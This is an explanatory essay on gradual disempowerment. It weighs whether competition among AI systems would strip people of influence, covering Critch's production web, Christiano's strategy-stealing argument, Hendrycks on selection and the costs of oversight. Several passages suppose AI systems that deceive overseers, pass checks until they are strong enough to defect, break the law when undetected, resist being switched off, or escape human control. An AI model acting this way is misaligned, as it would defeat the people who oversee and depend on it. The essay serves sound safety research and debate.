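# Would competition between AI systems keep people represented or disempower them?

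## What is in dispute, and the terms it needs

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which people lose their say over the economy, government and culture because artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them in one role after another, without any person or machine seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the concept in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They called the risk existential because they think the loss could be permanent. The scenario is driven by competitive pressure, which is the loss of customers, profit, security or votes that people suffer when they don't do what their rivals do. If AI systems decide faster and better than people, a firm or government that leaves decisions to people may lose to one that uses AI. Other writers accept that this pressure is real but think people can hand over decisions and keep their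 influence, as long as the systems making the decisions work faithfully for them.

### A saver and her pension

Suppose a pension provider puts an AI system in charge of a saver's investments. The system trades all day for reasons she could not follow even if she read them, and it earns more than the human managers did. She can see her balance and can move to another provider. She may have lost influence over her money, or she may just have a better agent. She could not follow the human managers' reasoning either, and few people would say that hiring a fund manager disempowers the client.

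The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, imagined a purer version of the arrangement, an investment fund with no people in it. Investors send it money and hope to get more back a couple of years later. Alexander thought, with some hesitation, that people would remain the "stockholders of last resort", because even if a company belongs to a fund that belongs to another fund, the chain of ownership ends with whoever put up the first money. But he also saw that if a hundred layers of companies stood between the savers and a mine, and each layer departed slightly from what the layer beneath it wanted, the hundredth could depart a great deal. He gave no figures, but if each layer kept 99 percent of the fidelity of the one before, and the errors never cancelled, about 37 percent would survive a hundred layers, even though the savers would still own their shares.

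Her case is hard to judge because it mixes two questions: who makes the decision and whose wishes the outcome follows. The table separates them.

| | The outcome follows the saver's wishes | The outcome follows someone else's wishes, or nobody's |
|---|---|---|
| The saver decides | She compares funds, picks a cheap one that holds no arms makers, and gets what she picked. | She picks from a menu on which her provider has put only its own expensive funds. |
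| An AI system decides | The system invests for the retirement she wants, leaves out arms makers because she objects to them, and changes course when she changes her mind. | The system steers her money into funds that pay her provider a commission. |

The disagreement is about whether handing decisions to competing AI systems would lead people to lose influence. Handing over decisions does not necessarily mean losing influence, because a person can get nearly all of what she wants without making any choices herself. She can also make every choice herself and get little of what she wants if the options are bad.

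### Delegation, influence and disempowerment

Delegation here means letting an AI system make a decision, not just advise on it. A saver who reads the system's recommendation and then signs has not delegated, but one who signs everything unread in effect has. Human oversight falls between advice and full delegation, with people checking an AI system's decisions and able to change them. A saver who lets the system trade for her exercises a little oversight when she looks at her balance and considers leaving, but none over any particular trade.

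Influence is the degree to which outcomes depend on what a person or group wants. The provider's system might happen to buy exactly the shares she would have chosen. She would be content, but she has influence only if the system would have bought different shares had she wanted them. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) makes the same distinction in a story about fully automated companies that supply people with plenty of cheap goods. Even the companies' own boards can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". People who are merely appeased may live very well without having any influence.

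The saver can have influence in this sense without understanding the trades, as long as they follow her wishes and she has some way to find out if they stop doing so. Much of the disagreement is about how hard that second condition is to meet when the system is much cleverer than she is.

Disempowerment is loss of influence, and it comes in two degrees. It is relative if people stay well off but direct a shrinking share of resources. For example, if the wealth of the saver's town grows a hundredfold while her share of it falls from a thousandth to a ten-thousandth, she becomes ten times richer. This could be pleasant. Alexander thought that if governments or charities gave every citizen a few shares in a fully automated economy, the result would be very good, at least for a while. But people with a smaller share of resources would be less able to compete for things in fixed supply, such as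 land or a parliamentary majority.

Disempowerment is absolute if people can no longer meet their basic needs. In Critch's story, the companies eventually use up arable land, drinking water and even oxygen, which machines can do without. Kulveit and colleagues also think the loss of influence could end in extinction, because human flourishing requires substantial resources globally. But relative disempowerment does not by itself imply absolute disempowerment. A saver with a tiny share of an enormous economy can still buy food, unless those with larger shares outbid her for the land that grows it or change the rules that protect her property.

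### Aligned to whom?

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. The system is aligned with its principal if it tries to do what that principal wants, so a claim that an AI is aligned needs to specify the principal. In the pension case, the principal might be the saver, her provider, the company that built the system, or a state that wants pension money to go into its own bonds. A system that steers her savings towards products that earn commissions may be perfectly aligned with the provider. Aligning it better with the provider would then leave her worse off, because it would get better at finding those commissions.

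Much of the debate depends on which principal a writer has in mind, meaning the person or organization an AI system serves. Kulveit and colleagues maintain that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to prevent disempowerment, which leaves open what would happen if the systems served everyone else. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supposes that developers solve alignment to "a given user and developer". He still expects people to hand over power step by step until AIs control the future. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, supposes that every person has an AI representative, an AI system aligned to that person which acts for them in markets, negotiations or politics. He thinks this would help slightly but would not be enough, partly because companies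 and governments are principals too and would have AI systems of their own. He illustrates this with invented figures, asking the reader to imagine that people now hold 60 percent of the world's agency, corporations 20 and states 20.

Even when the principal is named, "what its principal wants" is still vague. In an exchange with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Wei Dai objected that people make many mistakes about how to reach their own goals, so an AI system that respects those mistakes will lose to one that has no such person to defer to. Christiano answered that he had in mind instructions closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to "start a car company". Flexible influence means money, computing power, allies or other resources that the principal can decide later how to use. For the saver, that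 is the difference between telling the system to buy a certain carmaker's shares and telling it to make her richer while leaving her in charge of the money. The broader instruction lets the system compete with far fewer restrictions, but also gives it far more room to go wrong without her noticing.

### Three positions

One position is that competition removes human influence because organisations that replace people with AI outgrow those that do not. Once companies and states no longer need people's work or cooperation, they have little reason to act on people's wishes.

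The main proponents of the view that competition would disempower people are Critch, Mowshowitz, and Kulveit and his co-authors. Mowshowitz also doubts that humans would survive the process for long. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave a historical argument for the view in a 2025 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that Western states have treated their people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them.

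The opposing position is that AI representatives preserve human influence. If each person's AI system pursues her interests accurately and competes as well as any rival, she can delegate as much as everyone else does without losing influence.

Christiano made the central argument for this view but holds it with conditions. He said he was making his assumption for the sake of argument, and he worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI (one that does not pursue what they want) because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". A saver who did that would strengthen the competitor that her representative had to match.

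Another position accepts much of both views. It holds that AI systems would serve their principals well enough, but that only the few people who own the systems or command the state would keep their influence, and most people would lose theirs.

Its best-known advocate in this debate is Tom Davidson. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end in concentration of power, where a few people hold most influence. He knows of no version that avoids misalignment, disempowers everybody, and is about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or an AI-assisted coup by a small group. He therefore sees gradual disempowerment more as a useful way to think about other dangers than as a separate danger. He allows one partial exception, in which AI systems are moderately misaligned but don't seek power, and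 considers it distinct enough to deserve some attention.

### Where the argument came from

The debate is about ten years old. Alexander, who credited the philosopher Nick Land as his inspiration, used the term "ascended economy" for an economy whose activity drifts away from human control until no connection remains. His example was a maker of car batteries that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with algorithms and robots, each time for sound business reasons, until it sells batteries only for trucks that supply other companies like itself. He did not expect this to happen, because he thought a superintelligence would probably come out of a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. In a September 2019 post, Christiano instead assumed that people can copy any strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence, and gain as much by it. Critch, who had worked in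 algorithmic stock trading, published an essay in March 2021 that cites Alexander's idea and describes a "production web" of automated companies that ends in human extinction with no single culprit. Kulveit, Duvenaud and their four co-authors then extended the argument from the economy to states and culture. Earlier work in the debate had appeared on blogs and forums, but their paper was published in the 2025 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main academic venues.

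The gradual disempowerment these writers describe differs from the more familiar picture of a sudden AI takeover. In a sudden takeover, a power-seeking AI, one that tries to gain control its principal did not intend it to have, outmanoeuvres people after a jump in capability, or many AI systems betray people together. Gradual disempowerment requires neither. Somebody chooses each replacement, usually for a good reason, and often profits by it. Our saver's provider did not conspire against her when it bought a system that earns higher returns.

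The remedies also differ. Catching and shutting down a dangerous system could stop a takeover, but Critch concludes that fixing or stopping particular AI systems or companies would not be enough to stop a competitive process. He compares such a process to friends walking to a restaurant: if you distract one of them, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. Similarly, a company that gave up automation on principle would lose customers to its rivals, and would have to follow them or shrink. Critch concludes that reducing the competitive pressure itself may even be easier. The process could be fast or slow. He wrote both kinds of story, and in the fastest the machines' economy escapes human control within a couple of years. The two scenarios don't exclude each other, and Mowshowitz regards gradual disempowerment as what happens if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

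Five questions divide the three positions:

1. Does competition in fact make people give up oversight of AI systems, or do customers, courts and regulators reward those who keep it?
2. How accurately must an AI representative follow its principal's wishes, and how much speed or money can it give up to do so before it loses to less faithful rivals?
3. Could the AI systems of individuals hold their own against those of companies and states, which can pay for more and better ones?
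4. Would people's preferences remain their own if AI systems came to shape much of what they read, hear and believe?
5. Could people, companies and states agree to limit delegation, and keep the agreement when breaking it would pay?

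## The case that competition would remove human influence

People who expect competition to disempower humanity start from the reasons large institutions treat people tolerably well today. A supermarket stocks what its customers like because it wants their money, and the customers have money because employers want their work. A government that treats its people badly enough runs short of taxes, soldiers and clerks.

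### Six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the longer version of their paper, build the argument from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, by acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
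3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of control weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The economy, the state and culture depend on one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others.
6. If all of them fail people together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

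The argument depends mostly on the third claim. The fourth requires only that a better optimiser act on a flaw society already has. A games company that profits from compulsive play already has a reason to make its games compulsive, and an AI system that tests thousands of designs a day would probably find more compulsive ones than the company's designers did. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the argument but finds the first claim generous, because he thinks institutions often serve people terribly. In his view, people get by because modern economies produce so much that even terrible service is good enough.

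### Explicit and implicit control

Explicit control covers what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company, giving to charity or refusing to work for an arms maker. Implicit control is the influence they have merely because the institution needs them. A dictator can ignore an election, but he still needs police officers to turn up for work, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

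The two kinds overlap in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national output, and that for over a century about 60 percent of output has gone to pay for labour. Someone who buys a coffee sets farmers, shippers and baristas to work without instructing any of them. But she can buy it mainly because somebody pays her for her own work. If that pay stopped and nothing replaced it, she would lose her influence over what gets produced as well as her bargaining power at work.

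Political votes don't depend on wages so directly. The worry is that a government that could run the country without its citizens' cooperation would have less reason to respect their votes, especially if it no longer needed their taxes. Mowshowitz doubts that taxes matter so much. He puts more weight on people's ability to rebel, or simply not be around to do the work.

Kulveit and colleagues say that implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. This also makes their third claim hard to test, since every government and economy on record, including the cruellest, has needed large numbers of people.

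### Four reasons to hand decisions over

Kulveit and colleagues name four forces that would push firms towards AI, the most important being competitive pressure. They expect this pressure to extend beyond routine tasks to decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, and to put firms that keep strict human oversight at a disadvantage. The pressure could start before any AI system works alone. In a passage on gradual disempowerment, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants.

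Competition also favors AI systems because they are easier to multiply than people. Training a human expert takes years and produces one expert, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, run it day and night, and update every copy much faster than it could retrain its staff. Investors who want fast growth will therefore prefer businesses that don't have to hire people.

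Gaps in regulation could also give AI systems an advantage over human workers. Employers of people must deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. A system that did a job no better than a person, and cost the same before tax, could still be cheaper.

The remaining force, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, works through expectations. Suppose a law firm expects AI to draft its contracts in ten years. It hires fewer trainees now, and students who expect the same choose other careers. Ten years later the firm has few experienced drafters, so it needs the AI even if the AI is not as good as promised, and few people at the firm can tell whether the contracts are good.

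### What full review costs

The speed of AI systems puts pressure on human oversight. Suppose an insurer's AI system settles 1,000 claims an hour and a person needs five minutes to check one. Checking every claim would take about 83 reviewers working without a break. A single reviewer could check 12 an hour, or 1.2 percent of the claims.

Suppose, using invented prices, that a reviewer costs $40 an hour and the system costs 10 cents a claim to run. The insurer that reviews everything pays about $3,430 an hour, while a rival that reviews nothing pays $100. If a wrong decision costs the insurer $1,000 and its reviewers catch every one, full review pays for itself only while more than one in 300 of the system's decisions is wrong. Once the error rate falls below that, the insurer saves money by letting the reviewers go. It reaches that point sooner if its customers bear the losses.

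Review also takes time. The system makes a decision in 3.6 seconds, and a five-minute review hardly matters to someone waiting for an insurance payment. But in a negotiation with ten offers, each of which has to wait for the last, review would add 50 minutes to 36 seconds of work.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects firms to check AI systems carefully at first, then drop the checks to save money after months or years without a correction. The insurer's single reviewer shows how this could happen even if the system still makes mistakes. If one decision in 100,000 is wrong, the system makes a mistake about every 100 hours, but she comes across one only about every 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Mowshowitz adds that reviewers are not much of a safeguard if they know they can't decide better than the AI and expect to lose their jobs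 for slowing things down.

Still, the example assumes the most expensive kind of oversight, in which a person reviews every decision. Banks check a sample of card payments, set limits, and refer unusual cases to a person instead of having a clerk approve every payment. The insurer could do the same. Twelve random checks an hour, around the clock, come to more than 100,000 a year, enough to measure all but the rarest errors. Sampling works less well against a gradual change in the system's goals, because each decision may look reasonable on its own. So competition could make full review unaffordable and still leave a good deal of cheaper oversight in place. Data on adoption is needed to tell how much oversight firms have kept in practice.

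### How losses could feed one another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, the state and culture would protect people by correcting each other's failures, because each can corrupt the others just as easily. If the economy stopped paying people, voters could tax the AI companies and share out the money, and if the companies bought politicians, journalists could expose them. But companies can also use their money to influence both governments and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

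Solving an economic problem can also create a political one. A government that taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income might end poverty, but people who once funded the state would then depend on its payments, giving officials power over them. The incentive to use cheap, tireless AI staff applies everywhere at once, in ministries as much as in companies. The result could be a loop in which AI companies grow rich, spend some of the money on weakening regulation, and grow richer, while people have fewer and fewer means to oppose them. Cultural change could strengthen this loop if people came to rely on AI systems for news and companionship.

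The early stages might even feel good to workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a path, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first as machines take over tasks, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. Workers' pay would be rising in the years when they had the most power to object.

The tobacco example also counts against the argument, because the industry eventually lost much of that fight. Governments taxed cigarettes and restricted advertising, and smoking fell in many countries. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly answer that the voters, doctors and officials who won the fight were people whom society still needed. But then the loop becomes dangerous only after people have already lost a good deal of influence, and the argument has to rely on the four forces that push firms towards AI to explain the first losses.

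### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a scenario called the production web, in which the loss of human influence spreads through the economy. It begins with software that studies a company's cash flow, messages and working habits and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it manage their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

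Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with one another because they close deals faster than other companies. Robotic factories that can build almost anything join them. One company then produces an engineering assistant that can improve the management software, and from then on this web of companies can supply, run and upgrade itself. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

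So far hardly anyone has reason to complain, because goods are cheap and plentiful. But each company now pursues something like "maximising production". More exactly, it pursues whatever its AI learned when people first trained it towards profitable habits, and nobody can read the resulting networks to find out what that is. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Competition lawyers can't build a case either, since the law they use depends on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time people agree that the companies' aims threaten them, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up what people need to survive.

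### Why changing one firm would not be enough

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is agent-agnostic because it turns out much the same whichever person, firm or machine carries out each step. It is robust because participants who stray tend to rejoin the rest, as the friends do on their walk to the restaurant. Competitive pressure keeps the process on course. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, the mechanism a thermostat uses to keep a room at one temperature.

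He rewrites the story several times to show this. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do, and their software later produces the management software. In another, human institutions resist more. Banks automate to keep pace, and regulators demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow them or lose importance. By the time officials consider shutting the web down, they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

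In these stories, a firm that keeps its managers loses its place in the web to another firm, and the web grows elsewhere if a country keeps its rules.

In a companion story about human oversight, two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons. In one version the systems retaliate by themselves, and in the other they report to officials who have public orders to retaliate against any attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions. The officials could refuse in principle, but their only information about what is happening comes from the AI systems, and they have orders not to wait.

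Critch wrote all the endings, so their agreement is not evidence that real economies would behave this way. One reader objected that almost all the scenarios assume efficiency. In them, a large part of the economy always adopts the fastest arrangement, whereas real companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. Christiano replied to Critch that the real problem in such a story is AI systems that don't do what their users want. Critch accepts that some processes of this kind are good for people, and cites work showing that competition has sometimes pushed industries towards higher safety standards. He therefore needs a reason to expect competition to have the opposite effect here.

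### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection needs only variation, inheritance (he calls it retention) and differences in success, so it can act on things that aren't alive and have no genes. He expects AI systems to meet all three conditions, because companies will give their systems different goals and limits, developers will build new systems out of old ones or imitate the ones that sell, and some designs will spread faster than others.

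He then argues that selection would favour systems with weaker scruples. Suppose that 99 AI agents in 100 are told never to break the law, and one is told not to get caught breaking it. The lax agent can do everything a strict one can, and can also break the law when it expects to go undetected. If that lets lax agents spread 5 percent faster than strict ones in each generation of software, they make up half the population after about 94 generations, which takes less than two years with weekly updates.

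Hendrycks expects competition to favour AI systems with other unpleasant traits for similar reasons, such as seeming more useful than they are or being hard to switch off. He calls such systems selfish, meaning only that they behave in ways that spread them at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. He argues that a few responsible developers would not solve the problem, because less scrupulous systems built by others would outcompete theirs.

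Boudry (2025) accepts the three conditions in *The Selfish Machine*, a summary of a paper he wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich, but he points out that dogs meet them too. Breeders chose friendly dogs, and most dogs are now friendly. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safe flights. By the same arithmetic, if buyers and regulators made lax agents spread 5 percent more slowly than strict ones, the lax agents' share would fall from one in 100 to less than one in 10,000 over the same 94 generations.

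Hendrycks's conditions show that some selection will take place, but not what it will favour. His argument also requires buyers to reward harmful behaviour or fail to notice it. He has some grounds for expecting this, since buyers mostly see a system's results, not how it got them, and if AI systems come to design their successors, people will no longer do the choosing. Boudry agrees that AI systems competing without human control over which ones survive could become dangerous, but he sees no sign that we are heading that way. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), asked why Hendrycks had offered no formal model when biology and economics have many. His request was reasonable, because the result depends on whether that 5 percent is an advantage or a handicap.

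### From "AI systems decide" to "outcomes stop following what people want"

These arguments make it plausible that AI systems would come to make most decisions, but they don't yet show that people would lose influence. For example, a saver who lets an AI system manage her pension no longer makes the investment decisions, but her money may still go where she wants.

Mowshowitz expects people to lose control even if AI systems obey their users. He assumes, as Kulveit and colleagues do without saying so, that people will increasingly let AI systems act on their own because this is more efficient. In his view, anyone who wants something will have to give an AI system that goal and let it gather resources, or lose to someone who did. But the winning system would still be pursuing a goal that a person gave it, so that person would get the outcome she wanted even though she no longer made any decisions.

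People could lose influence if AI systems pursued their good instead of their wishes. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines AI that acts in humanity's best interests and becomes like a court-appointed guardian, looking after people who could only do worse by deciding for themselves. He thinks nothing could make up for this loss of autonomy. But people could have AI systems that take instructions, so Krook has to explain why they would end up with ones that overrule them, as a guardian can overrule its ward. His answer is that they would gradually hand over their choices to get better results, and lose the skill of making them.

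People could also lose influence through the combined effect of many AI systems' decisions. Kulveit and colleagues say that society can drift away from human interests even while each system successfully follows the goals set for it. Drivers who each take the quickest route can produce a traffic jam that none of them wanted, and companies whose AI systems each lobby for a helpful exemption could end up with laws that suit nobody. People have sometimes solved this old problem by agreeing on rules, so the argument has to show that AI would make the problem worse or agreement harder.

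Finally, people might lose the ability to change the goals they had set. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. It warns that many individually reasonable delegations could together weaken the institutions through which people make these changes, until their authority was only formal. It is not obvious that competition alone would cause this. Checking 1,000 decisions an hour takes 83 reviewers, but giving the system a new objective once a month takes one person an afternoon, so a rival that stopped doing so would save almost no labor. Those who expect disempowerment still need to show why people would also lose the ability to change objectives, or why keeping it would not be enough.

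## The case that AI representatives would preserve human influence

The case for AI representatives depends on their competing as well as any rival. Christiano's 2019 post on strategy-stealing makes the main argument that they could. He had in mind an unaligned rival AI, which has no principal to look after and can put all its resources into its own goal.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The name comes from the study of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If she had one, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then use her strategy as if he were second. The extra mark never hurts him, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible. The proof works even if nobody knows what the strategy is.

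Christiano's version starts with people controlling 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controlling 1 percent. The AI follows whatever plan gains it the most influence over the future. Christiano then divides people into 99 groups with 1 percent each and assumes that each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI. The 100 competitors have equal resources and skill, so each should expect a hundredth of the eventual influence, and people together should expect 99 percent. Christiano credits this result to the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who had studied what coalitions can secure in unit-sum games, where the players divide a fixed total.

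The strategy-stealing assumption, that each group can be as effective as an unaligned AI, is plausible for many ways of gaining influence. For example, if an unaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned one can make the same trades and pay the profits to the people it represents.

The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run. Suppose an AI wants to fill the world with paperclips. It would first need money, computing power and allies. A group of people could copy the steps it takes to gain these and decide later how to use them. Copying the paperclip factories that the AI builds afterward wouldn't help the group, because it doesn't share the AI's goal. This assumes that people lose nothing by keeping their options open.

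The argument also depends on people starting with a large majority. If the unaligned AI held 40 percent, people could form only one group of that size, with 20 percent left over, and copying would guarantee them only half. Christiano's argument doesn't cover how people would get that majority. If developers failed to align their systems and sold them anyway, unaligned AI might hold far more than 1 percent from the start.

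Secrecy is another difficulty, because an AI that hid its existence could attack before anyone knew there was a contest. The assumption requires only that an equally good strategy be open to people, not that they watch a rival and imitate it. But if whoever strikes first takes everything, people gain nothing from the fact that they could have struck first too. The symmetry argument therefore fits a long competition for money and allies much better than a war.

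### Eleven ways the assumption could fail

Christiano listed eleven possible failures himself:

1. People may be unable to build capable AI systems that are aligned with them. He thought this the most important failure.
2. Values may drift from one generation to the next, so that the people who inherit the influence want different things.
3. Institutions can pursue aims of their own, and some aims may make an institution more effective than others.
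4. People are fragile. An AI that needs no food or clean air can threaten to release a plague.
5. An aligned AI has to protect its principal from manipulation, while an unaligned AI may have no such weak point.
6. It may be easier to persuade people of some values than of others.
7. A minority could threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half, and a majority cannot copy that threat.
8. An unaligned AI may take risks with everyone's survival that people would refuse.
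9. AI systems with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to form a coalition than people do.
10. Some actors may behave oddly because they suspect that they live in a simulation.
11. People care about other things besides long-run influence, and spend resources on them.

If people held 99 percent of resources and invested a tenth of that in future influence, while the AI invested all of its 1 percent, the AI would account for about 9 percent of the investment. Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage that would leave the basic dynamics unchanged. Wei Dai replied that a one-time loss could still deprive people of much of the future's potential value, if on reflection they would wish they had cared more about the future.

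Dai also doubted that people could steal a strategy too complex for them to understand. Christiano answered that an AI representative should act on what its principal would want on reflection. For example, she may be unable to tell whether she still controls her company, so the system has to keep her in control in the sense she would accept if she understood the situation. The system can then use strategies she could never understand, but she depends on its judgement of what she would want.

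Christiano concluded that the assumption is not strictly true but is a good enough approximation to reason from. Someone can accept this and still be pessimistic, because the first failure on the list would be enough to defeat the argument.

### Christiano's question to Critch

When Critch published his story of the production web in 2021, Christiano objected in the comments that it did not explain how the companies' owners lost out. He argued that a company aligned with its shareholders would also automate fully, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could, and he asked at what point it would use its resources against the shareholders' interests. If food and oxygen ran short, the shareholders would badly want both, and he expected aligned systems to work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for the factories.

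Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive. At first it meets regularly with the board, and the directors correct its decisions. Then the directors find that the meetings slow the company down, and they tell it to carry on without meeting them. It may warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all boards kept their meetings, but none dares to do so alone. They fail to reach an agreement, partly because of competition law, so boards approve each step away from what shareholders want.

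He also objected that Christiano treats alignment as something a system either has or lacks. A system that is 99.99 percent aligned may sound aligned, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

Christiano replied that Critch's chief executive was misaligned in the ordinary sense. A system that takes its owner's property and gives it back only when she checks on it every day has the problem that alignment research is meant to solve. An aligned chief executive would keep serving the board after the meetings stopped.

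Critch's answer explains why boards would stop checking, but the drift that follows is what harms shareholders, and a system aligned in Christiano's sense would not drift. Another reader suggested that Critch and Christiano might be imagining different kinds of check. If a few people can realign a system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, as Critch supposed, but if realigning it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's description fits better.

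Critch also thought that competitors with no plan except to acquire more resources tend to beat those that want something else, such as good relationships between parents and children. Christiano replied that those seeking only resources win very slowly. He estimated that if most people save 99 percent of their income and one person saves 95 percent, her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, her share would fall by only about 31 percent, and she would be nearly 6,900 times richer.

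Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. A ruthless business culture might make one country slightly more productive, and its rival would then tolerate the same culture at home, with each step too small to prompt a treaty. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would race each other to human extinction in this way during the century, and at most about a 3 percent chance that a single power would take over the world.

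The researcher Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion, thought aligned AI advisers would prevent most such scenarios. They would warn the leaders of the major powers that the race was going to kill them. There are few enough of these leaders that they could negotiate with each other, and they have the power to restrain companies and smaller countries. He conceded that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

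### Delegating and keeping the proceeds

Davidson goes further than Christiano. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. He says people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

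Suppose two towns on the same river want to avoid floods. One council votes on every change to the sluice gates, and the streets flood before it finishes voting. The other council tells an AI system to keep the houses dry and to spare the farmland where it can. The second town makes fewer decisions about the river, but its residents' preferences have more effect on where the water goes.

By the same reasoning, Davidson doesn't see why competition would push people to let AI systems own wealth. Someone who wants to keep up can let her AI make as much money as possible without oversight and still own the money. Suppose two savers start with $100,000 each. One approves every trade and earns 4 percent a year, while the other lets her AI trade without oversight and earns 8 percent. After 20 years, the first has about $219,000 and the second about $466,000. If both can spend their money as they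 like, the one who delegated has more influence.

He makes a similar point about the economy as a whole. If AI systems receive no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do receive wages, companies can make so many copies of them that their pay may fall to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over. He concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so the argument is weaker for most people's share of income than for humanity's total share.

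The saver who delegates can also easily check on her system by withdrawing some money and seeing whether it arrives, but this shows only that the system pays out now. A system that planned to stop paying once it was strong enough would pass every test until then. Davidson's argument rules out a loss of influence through delegation itself, but not through misalignment that nobody notices.

Davidson also suggests that giving everyone an AI that actively represented their political interests could fix many of the problems of overseeing a government that relies on AI. Few citizens have time to read a planning law, but an AI representative could read all of them and object to the ones that affected the person it represented. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, recommended AI representatives in 2025 as a remedy for gradual disempowerment.

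### Bargaining between representatives

Even if AI systems represent people faithfully, their separate decisions could add up to a result that nobody wants, as drivers' decisions do in a traffic jam. To address this, Seb Krier proposes "Coasean bargaining at scale", in which AI agents negotiate on behalf of everyone a decision affects, using little time or money. According to the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, people can bargain their way to the best joint outcome without a government's help if property rights are clear and making a deal takes little enough time, effort and money.

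Those costs are usually the obstacle. Suppose a nightclub earns $3,000 a week by staying open late, and the noise costs each of 400 neighbours the equivalent of $10, or $4,000 in all. If the club has the right to make noise, the neighbours could pay it $3,500 to close early and everyone would be better off. But if arranging this takes $15 worth of each neighbour's time, it costs $6,000 in all and the deal doesn't happen. If AI representatives could arrange it for 5 cents per neighbour, it would cost $20.

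*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) applies the idea to writers and artists whose work AI companies use for training. A single illustrator's licence is worth too little to justify weeks of negotiation, so she usually gets no deal. With a personal AI agent on each side, she could negotiate payment and permissions at low cost. The paper also proposes two layers of governance to supervise the agents, because markets where agents deal with each other could fail in new ways.

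Some economists go further and suggest that AI agents could bring about a "Coasean Singularity", a dramatic fall in the cost of making agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) takes up this idea. It describes ways for agents built on language models to write and carry out their own contracts, and a bargaining test of whether self-interested agents cooperate. The agents are meant to act selfishly for their principals and to cooperate only when both sides gain.

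Each of the nightclub's neighbours gets a quiet night whether or not she helps pay for it, so a representative that serves only her has a reason to say that the noise doesn't bother her. Making negotiation easier doesn't remove that incentive. Bargaining also gives more weight to people with more money. If the neighbours had to buy their quiet, a poor one might lose just as much sleep as a rich one but be able to offer much less to stop the noise.

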